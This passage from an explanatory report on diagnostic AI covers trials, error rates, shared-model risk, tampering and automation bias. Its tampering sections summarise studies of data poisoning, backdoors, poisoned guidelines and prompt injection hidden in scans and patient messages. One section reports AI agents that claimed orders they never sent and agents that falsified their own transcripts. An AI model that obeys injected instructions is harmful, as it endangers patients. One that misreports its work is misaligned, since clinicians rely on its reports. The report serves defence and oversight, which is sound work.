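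One possible reason is that the software used antibiotic orders as an input, so it partly picked out patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that it also gave each input the same weight in every hospital. Epic's second version, released in 2022, can be trained on each hospital's own records.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, higher than the old version's at every site. Correct alarms typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which could save lives.

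But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 points out of 100 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its staff too many alarms to handle. Even with the right setting at each site, only 13–26% of alarms were correct, or about three to seven false alarms for every real case, and 40% of cases still raised no alarm in time. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

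### Advice that leaves something out

For LLMs, the most detailed measurement of harmful advice is NOHARM, a test that Wu and colleagues first published in 2025 and have since updated. They based its 100 cases on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Across these cases they listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, and three doctors rated each one from clearly harmful to essential. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

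The researchers then tested 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools did best. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

Some of the advice was outright wrong. For a cancer patient who had reacted dangerously to an immunotherapy infusion, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose with precautions, while the newer GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it and consulting an allergy specialist.

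NOHARM's error rates may overestimate those in ordinary practice. An LLM graded the answers and often counted a step as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned follow-up or advice to the patient, which a doctor might provide anyway. Wu and colleagues say that the figures are not rates of harm in real care. But a test of this size could easily miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases, and a widely used system would make that error often.

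Wu and colleagues also randomly varied whether 101 American doctors could use AI on these cases. The doctors wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out good suggestions the AI had made.

Doctors can't grade every new model by hand. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) therefore proposes a jury of several LLMs to judge how harmful an answer is. This would be much faster, but the LLMs may share the faults of the model they judge, so doctors would still need to grade a sample of answers.

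### When patients ask the AI themselves

Unlike a doctor, a patient at home often can't add a step that an LLM left out. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judges urgency. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 versions, the chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

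ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about two emergency conditions. Of those 33 answers, 28 concerned an asthma attack. In another 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke, the chatbot never underestimated the urgency, so the widely publicised 52% figure does not mean that it misses half of all emergencies. It seems to recognise the classic ones but struggle when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. In the asthma case, it identified a sign that the patient's breathing was beginning to fail but dismissed it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

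A second failure is perhaps more worrying. When a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, the chatbot displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, it displayed the helpline in none. Wu and colleagues found the same sensitivity to irrelevant details.

Having to choose one of four options may have affected the results. A free-text answer could say "see a doctor tomorrow, but call an ambulance if you get more breathless", which no single option can express. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that LLMs behave differently when they have to pick a letter. It claims that researchers also need to measure the effect of the format, but not that a natural conversation solves the problem.

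Newer models have done better on a different set of questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Comparable results for models released in autumn 2026 do not appear to be public yet.

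All these tests gave the AI a well-written case, but real patients have to describe their own symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations, name the possible conditions and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. When given the full case directly, the LLMs named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same LLMs did so in less than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. They were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

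Part of the problem was that people left important information out of their first message, which happened in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and an LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

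Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. Exam questions on the same topics did not, and conversations in which an LLM played the patient did so only weakly. The three models are old by now, and newer ones may generate better questions, but developers will have to test them with real people to find out.

### Trials that found benefits

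A hospital can't learn from an AI's error count whether patients would be better off without it. The strongest evidence that AI can help comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each X-ray in the usual way. In the other, software sent each X-ray to one radiologist or two and helped them find suspicious areas. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0.

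Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some tumours would never have caused trouble. The researchers also counted cancers found between screenings, which include the dangerous ones that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI was not much worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and false alarms were equally common in both groups.

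This is good evidence for using this software in this way, but not for leaving it to work alone, because at least one radiologist still read every X-ray.

The evidence from Kenya is more mixed. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during a visit. Green means no concerns, yellow means optional advice, and red means a warning the clinician must acknowledge. Early versions gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold before clinicians learned to ignore them.

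*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits with and without a decision-support tool that ran on GPT-4o. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Patients were no more likely to say they felt better with the tool than without it. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

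Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a stricter trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly gave the tool to about half of 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients in total. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI.

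Better notes may do little for patients who would mostly recover anyway. Epocrates reports that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit in such a setting. Some individuals may still benefit greatly. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart defect a clinician says she would have missed without the tool.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from AI Consult and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They did not attribute any death or hospital admission in the trial to the tool.

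### One model in a hundred hospitals

An error rate indicates how many patients an AI will harm on average, but not whether the harm will come all at once. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of 100 hospitals has its own diagnostic model, and each model has a 1% chance per year of developing a serious fault, independently of the others. On average, one hospital a year has a failure. If all 100 hospitals instead use the same model, with the same 1% chance of a serious fault, the average is still one hospital a year, but we should expect no failures in 99 years out of 100 and a failure at every hospital in the other year.

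| | 100 separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals that fail per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without any failure | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more hospitals fail in the same year | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |

The shared model will look safer for most of the time it is in use. After ten years there is a 90% chance that it has never failed, while the hospitals with separate models will almost certainly have had some failures.

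The concentration matters because each failure can do more harm when hospitals fail together. If one hospital suddenly diagnoses half as many strokes as its neighbours, somebody may ask why, but if all 100 make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. There is also no unaffected hospital nearby to take over the patients or give a second opinion.

Sharing also has advantages, because a hundred hospitals can pay for far more testing together than any of them could alone, and one repair fixes the problem everywhere. If the extra testing halves the chance of a fault from 1% to 0.5%, the average harm also halves. That would make sharing worthwhile for minor faults. For serious faults, it depends on how much worse it is for every hospital's system to fail at once, which nobody has measured.

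Most real hospitals are somewhere between these two extremes. Those that use the second version of Epic's sepsis software share its design, so a design fault would affect them all. Each can train the software on its own patients, however, so a fault in the training may stay local. Products with different names may also be built on the same LLM. Using models from different companies can help a little. Wu and colleagues found that an LLM improved a different model's advice by 2.6 percentage points more, on their scale, than it improved its own. That fits the idea that different models make partly different mistakes, though they clearly still share many.

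Chatbots reach even more people. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites OpenAI figures that about 40 million American adults use ChatGPT Health for health advice every day, though this may refer to ChatGPT as a whole. If, again with invented rates, one in 1,000 of them had an emergency and the chatbot wrongly told 5% of those to wait, that would be 2,000 people a day. An update that raised the 5% to 10% would add 2,000 more a day. Some of them would go to hospital anyway, but no single hospital would see enough of the others to notice a change.

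The vendor can limit this by releasing updates in stages, as phone operators do, and comparing the first users' results with other users'. Hospitals can also have doctors diagnose a small random sample of patients without seeing the AI's answer. Comparing the doctors' diagnoses with the AI's can reveal a fault that is present at every hospital.

### Could misdiagnosis become a mass catastrophe?

For most diseases, misdiagnosing one patient doesn't make anyone else ill, so the harm is limited to the patients the system assesses before someone finds the fault. That number can still be large, especially for diseases that develop slowly.

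The MASAI results allow a rough estimate. In the group with AI, about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, and screening found 6.4 of them. Suppose a national programme screened a million women a year using software alone, and an update halved the number of cancers it found. The programme would miss an extra 3,200 cancers a year. The trial needed about two years of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed, so a programme that relied on the same measure could take just as long to discover the fault. By then it would have missed an extra 6,400. Many of these women would start treatment late, though not all of them would die. This would be a terrible medical scandal, but it is best understood as thousands of separate harms with one cause, and it would end when the programme withdrew the update.

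A contagious disease removes the limit, since each undiagnosed patient can infect others. Suppose a new infection has 50 cases and the number doubles every four days. If doctors recognise it 28 days late, the number will have doubled seven times, to 6,400. After another 28 days it would be over 800,000, if nothing else slowed the spread.

A diagnostic AI could contribute to such a delay because its training data would not include patients with a new disease. It might label all the first cases as flu or ordinary pneumonia. A single doctor might make the same mistake, but if many doctors see these patients, one may be puzzled enough to send a sample to a laboratory. A shared model, however, could give every clinic the same plausible answer. Such tools are already used where a new infection might first appear, since 60% of the patients in the Kenyan trial had a fever or an infection.

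There appears to be no public report of AI causing doctors to miss an epidemic, and several other ways of detecting one would have to fail too. Laboratories, death records and sewage tests can all reveal an outbreak without a correct diagnosis in a clinic. AI that compares records from many clinics might also notice an unusual cluster before any doctor does. The danger is greatest if these other sources come to depend on the same AI, because one error could then affect them all (a common-cause failure). This could happen if health authorities count only the diagnoses the AI writes, or if laboratories test only the patients it selects. Health authorities can guard against it by testing a random sample of patients with fever for a wide range of infections, whatever the AI has diagnosed.

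An AI that overestimates danger could also do widespread harm during an epidemic by sending so many worried people to hospital that the seriously ill can't get in. ChatGPT Health gave overcautious advice in 65% of its answers to non-urgent cases, but mostly recommended an ordinary appointment and never the emergency department. Even these extra appointments waste money and doctors' time, and in an epidemic they could bring healthy people into waiting rooms with infectious ones.

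## Protecting diagnostic systems from tampering

A diagnostic AI that scores well in every test can still give a dangerous answer if somebody has tampered with what it learns from or reads. False information can get in through the training data, the reference material the AI looks up, the patient's record, the image, or the prompt (the instructions and questions people give it). The entry point largely determines who gets hurt. Poisoned training data can affect every hospital that uses the model, while altering a scan affects only one patient but lets the attacker choose which one.

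### Training data

An LLM learns medicine from collections of text too large for anyone to read in full. If somebody adds false medical articles, the model may repeat their claims. Daniel Alber and others tested this in an experiment published in Nature Medicine in January 2025. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they put medical misinformation into 0.001% of the training data, and harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard tests stayed the same, so a hospital that relied on those scores would have had no warning.

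*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attacker doesn't need more documents to plant a backdoor as training collections grow. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. About 250 documents were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion adjustable values, even though the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text. The experiment wasn't about medicine, and changing what a model tells everybody about a drug may take more documents than planting a backdoor that is inactive most of the time.

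Tampering can also happen after training. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's adjustable values, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. This matters for hospitals because privacy rules often lead them to run freely available models on their own computers. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend that a hospital's IT staff verify where a model and its training data came from and what changed along the way. They warn that further safety training is no substitute, since Anthropic found that backdoors can survive it.

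A poisoned model would probably answer well on most subjects but be consistently wrong about one. Alber's team built a screen to catch such wrong answers. It compares the claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drugs treat which diseases. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. It works regardless of how the false claim got into the model. But it checks only what an answer contains, so it would probably miss a dangerous omission, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM test.

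### Reference material

Many medical AI systems look up guidelines before they answer. This keeps the answers current, but anyone who can edit the guidelines can change the advice without altering the model. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, malicious text that these systems encounter during use is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

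*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 LLMs on 500 simulated hospital cases. In each case, the LLM had to choose between a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one alteration. The LLMs chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time. They chose it most often when the alteration removed a drug warning (61.7%) and least often when it marked the guideline as outdated (11.9%), probably because a deleted warning leaves no visible error in the text. The exact figures for each kind of alteration are doubtful, because the preprint's categories add up to 12,002 decisions and the experiment had only 10,500.

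The LLMs chose whichever excerpt came first in about 73% of decisions, and in two-thirds of their wrong choices they described the excerpts as equivalent. This suggests that much of the time they weren't comparing the two texts. A developer can test for this by asking again with the order reversed and checking whether the choice changes.

A hospital can keep an approved collection of guidelines that only a few named people may change, and have software check each document against a separately stored digital fingerprint before every lookup. This is safer than relying on the LLM to recognise a genuine guideline, but it won't help if a document was already wrong when the hospital approved it.

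### The patient's record

A false entry in a patient's record can mislead the AI even if the model and the guidelines are sound. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six LLMs on 300 cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). The LLMs elaborated on the invented details in 50–82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Adding a caution to the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Newer models may not be better. The software vendor Respan reports second-hand that GPT-5 had a rate of 65% in a follow-up, worse than GPT-4o's 53% without the caution.

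The apparent source of a false claim also affects how likely an LLM is to accept it. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that, in a test of 20 LLMs, mistakes in realistic discharge notes fooled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. An attacker who can write in a hospital's records therefore has an advantage over one who can only post online.

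Simple software can check many entries without any medical reasoning. If a note mentions a potassium result, the laboratory's system should contain the same result for the same patient and date. If it doesn't, that is a warning sign. False reports of symptoms are harder to detect because often only the patient can confirm a symptom.

### The image

Researchers have known for years that changes too small for a person to notice can make image-reading AI give wrong answers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson et al., 2018) demonstrated this for AI in three areas of medicine. The attacks worked whether or not the attacker knew the program's inner workings. The paper also argued that the way healthcare is paid for creates incentives for fraud. For instance, a clinic that insurers pay per operation would profit if the software found more reasons to operate.

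In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used AI to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them. The altered scans fooled three expert radiologists and a diagnostic AI. Warning the radiologists helped only partly. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the altered scans of one kind and 87% of the other, according to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021). Mirsky's team also intercepted and altered scans inside a working hospital's network during a covert security test.

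An attacker can hide an instruction in a medical image given to an AI that reads both images and text, without altering the tumour it shows. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, using images of 18 patients with confirmed cancer. They asked vision language models to describe the images, with and without an instruction to report that the organ was healthy. Some instructions were hard for a person to see.

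| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The middle column shows that no hospital should have used these models to look for cancer in the first place, and they are now old. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 100 video clips of operations. The accuracy of the most resistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 50% when misleading text stayed on screen throughout, though its answers sometimes included a warning that the text didn't fit the video. The attack made models overlook real bleeding and also report bleeding that wasn't there.

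Signed images can stop much of this. The scanner attaches a digital signature to each new image, and the diagnostic software rejects any image that no longer matches its signature. This catches a changed tumour or added text if the tampering happened after signing, but it doesn't catch tampering on the scanner itself. Images from an outside clinic may arrive unsigned, in which case the hospital can request the originals from the clinic and compare them. It can also run software that flags any writing the scanner wouldn't normally add.

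### The prompt

An attacker can also alter the question on its way to the AI. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial LLMs, and added hidden instructions or invented research to the patient's messages. The LLMs gave the unsafe advice the researchers were trying to elicit in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without tampering.

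Lee and colleagues then tested larger models on a case involving a pregnant patient and thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. Under attack, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the attack. Five attempts per model are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably, but they show that the models' safeguards could fail. There appear to be no public results of this kind for the leading models of autumn 2026.

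In the test with the larger models, malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message. Code with that much control could probably also change the reply on the screen, so even an LLM that resisted every hidden instruction wouldn't fully protect the patient.

Hidden instructions work because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it examines as one stream of input. Clusmann's team thinks this is probably a fundamental weakness of LLMs and hard to fix. Developers can mark which parts of the input are data and train the LLM not to obey them, but limiting what the LLM can do after reading outside material separates instructions from data more firmly. For example, one LLM could read a referral letter and fill in a form that only lets it enter numbers and choose symptoms and drugs from fixed lists. A second program, which never sees the letter, would then suggest a diagnosis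 from the form. An instruction hidden in the letter couldn't reach the second program, though a false age or symptom still could.

For the AI's output, Goh and colleagues recommend enforcing limits on tool calls, much like those of Doshi and colleagues, and requiring a clinician to approve any change to the patient's record.

### How far the experiments carry over to hospitals

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers gave the false material directly to the AI. A real attacker would first have to get into the hospital's network, the patient's device or a supplier's data. Usually, nobody reviewed the AI's answer either, whereas a doctor in a hospital might notice an error because they know, for example, that the patient had a positive biopsy last week. The success rates therefore measure how often an attack could work once the attacker has access, not how many patients would be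 harmed.

The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes both Clusmann's experiment and the one with invented details as unlike real-world use, because the researchers deliberately misrepresented facts. That is a good reason not to use their figures to estimate how often models err when nobody is trying to mislead them. It is a weaker objection to using them to study attacks, since an attacker would do the same.

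As of November 2026, there appear to be no known attacks on diagnostic AI in real use. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks such as ransomware affect millions of patient records every year, but stealing or locking records is presumably an easier way for criminals to make money than falsifying diagnoses. Falsified diagnoses might also be harder to detect. A hospital soon learns of a ransom attack because the criminals ask for money, while an error caused by an altered scan might pass for an ordinary misdiagnosis. The lack of known cases is therefore reassuring about large, crude attacks but only weak evidence against a few quiet ones.

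### When the AI itself writes the false entry

Some medical agents can now write to patient records as well as read them. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests such agents in a simulated record system, with tools to order drugs, request referrals and message patients. A false entry may therefore come from the agent itself, and controls on outside data will not stop it.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested two freely available models on 315 tasks in another simulated record system. The agent broke at least one safety rule in 25% of 1,260 runs. Common problems included skipping a required laboratory test and reporting an order it had never sent. These errors were probably unintentional, but the next doctor would read the same false entry if the agent had written it to serve some other goal. No public case shows an AI deliberately falsifying a diagnosis, although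 OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts in the Hugging Face incident.

The hospital can keep laboratory results and original images where the agent can read but not change them, and label everything the agent writes. Whoever checks the agent's work should compare it with those originals, not with the agent's explanation. When Ghafouri asked other LLMs to judge the agents' work, showing them the agent's reasoning made them 18 percentage points worse at noticing false values.

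### Errors confined to certain patients

Poisoning or misaligned behaviour may affect only one group of patients, and an ordinary accuracy test can easily miss this. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to every patient with a rare blood disease that affects one in 2,000. A test on 1,000 random patients has a 61% chance of including none of them. Even in a much larger test, these errors would lower overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice. A test on 50 patients with the disease would reveal the problem, but the testers would first have to think of checking that group.

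Backdoors are even harder to detect, because the trigger could be a phrase that no tester would try. Without the trigger, a backdoor can stay hidden in even the most demanding case. Goh's team suggests that a poisoned model is more likely to be exposed by complex cases that require several steps of reasoning, which may be true when the model has learned false medical information rather than a backdoor.

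Test cases with known answers are still useful for detecting later changes. A hospital can run the same few hundred old cases, drawn from many groups of patients, every week and after each update. If an answer changes without explanation, somebody may have altered the model or its reference material. The hospital should keep the cases secret and make them look like ordinary work, so that neither an attacker nor the AI can treat them differently. A fault present from the beginning will show up only if one of the cases triggers it.

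### A second system that fails differently

A second diagnostic system can reveal tampering by giving a different answer from the first, as long as the two don't share a fault. Clusmann's team had a second copy of the same model look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer, but this didn't significantly improve results for three of the four models tested.

Using several different LLMs may not be enough either. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in records of agents' work, such as a wrong patient or a dose ten times too high, and asked six LLMs to find them. When the LLMs saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't tell good work from bad. They did far better with the full record, including the hospital system's replies. But all six together were only slightly better than the best one alone, because they largely made the same mistakes.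 MedGemma, the only one with special medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the others missed none.

A simple program that follows fixed rules made very different mistakes from the LLMs. The table shows how many planted errors each method caught when the LLMs had the full record and decided by majority vote.

| Planted error | Fixed rules | Six LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Required laboratory test skipped | 100% | 95% |
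| Wrong unit for a dose or value | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| False value reported | 70% | 35% |
| All 416 errors | 71% | 87% |

Together the rules and the LLMs caught 97% of the errors. This is encouraging, but each record contained only one error, the tasks were short, and no attacker was trying to get past the checks. The LLMs' poor result on false values is also worrying, because a forger would plant false values. In nine of 40 cases that Ghafouri reviewed, an LLM noticed that a value contradicted the patient's record and still called the work safe.

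The two systems need separate sources of information as well as different designs. Clinicians also need time to work out which of the systems' warnings are correct. Ghafouri estimates that if one in 100 records contained an error, only about a quarter of the best LLM's warnings would be correct.

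## Keeping clinicians able to catch an AI's mistakes

Most plans for medical AI rely on clinicians to correct its mistakes, but automation bias can lead them to accept those mistakes instead. Researchers have measured how often this happens by deliberately showing doctors wrong AI advice and seeing whether they follow it.

### What doctors do with a wrong answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale used to help decide what happens to the patient next. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

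| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still got most of these images wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate. A real product should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. But its errors may be no easier to catch, because a radiologist who has seen the software get 200 images right has more reason to trust it on the next one.

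AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller experiment with a commercial product, in which ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with it. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers the readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Where the AI had marked something harmless, they did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of the healthy women instead of 21%. Eye-tracking showed that they looked only a few per cent less closely at the cancers the AI had missed, so they may have looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them.

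False alarms can still mislead beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for bulging blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated scans with a false AI alarm as normal 23% of the time, compared with 63% when they saw the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers rated them as normal 63% of the time either way.

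Advice from an LLM has a similar effect. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI, which taught them to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and was free to use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given sound advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The 73% includes the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the other three was probably larger. The trial was small and appeared as a preprint, but it suggests that such training may not be enough on its own to protect doctors from an AI's mistakes.

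### Whether doctors lose the skill

A doctor who regularly works with AI might also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after they introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Some later examinations were done without AI because the software was on only on some days. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

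The comparison was not randomised, and a lot else changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and these patients may have been different.

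The study's own figures give another reason for doubt. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before they had it. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues favor the explanation that the doctors' unaided work had deteriorated. They add that trials may therefore exaggerate AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors who have become worse at working without it. The data can't show which explanation is right, and in a later reply to critics they called the work "hypothesis-generating".

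Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline. They followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors' detection without AI stayed steady, and those who had been good at detection before seem to have improved. But the study left out novices, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the team included developers of this kind of AI software.

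The worry that experienced doctors will lose skill is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Less is known about trainees, who may never acquire the skill. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) describes an editorial warning that AI could hide a trainee's weakness until the trainee has to work without the software.

Patients may still benefit while the software is working. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied American veterans' hospitals, some of which received the software by random selection. The share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 sites with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites without it. A hospital that gave up AI to protect its doctors' skills would probably miss more adenomas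 today. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, suggest a less drastic remedy. Doctors would regularly work with the AI switched off, and the hospital would track their results with and without it separately. The hospital would then see a decline in skill before an outage or a faulty update exposed it.

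### Four ways to arrange the review

The most cautious arrangement is for **the doctor to decide first** and see the AI's answer afterwards. The doctor keeps practising, and the hospital gets a record of what each would have decided alone, so it can tell whether the doctor's changes of mind help. However, the AI saves no reading time, and the doctor may abandon a correct judgement after seeing its answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* tested this order with trainee radiologists. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI, which suggests they were reassured without looking again. Even the first judgement may suffer, since Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors detected fewer breast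 cancers when they expected AI support.

**The AI can also be the second reader.** Many European programmes have two radiologists read each breast X-ray. AI can replace one of them, with other doctors deciding when the two readers disagree. A 2023 Swedish study by Karin Dembrower and others compared the two arrangements on the same 55,581 women. One radiologist plus AI detected 261 cancers, and two radiologists detected 250. Replacing one radiologist with AI roughly halves the reading work, but the arrangement fails when the radiologist and the AI miss the same cancer, or when the doctors who settle disagreements habitually side with one of them. It works best if the radiologist decides before seeing the AI's marks. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, note that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that a human and an AI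 will catch each other's errors.

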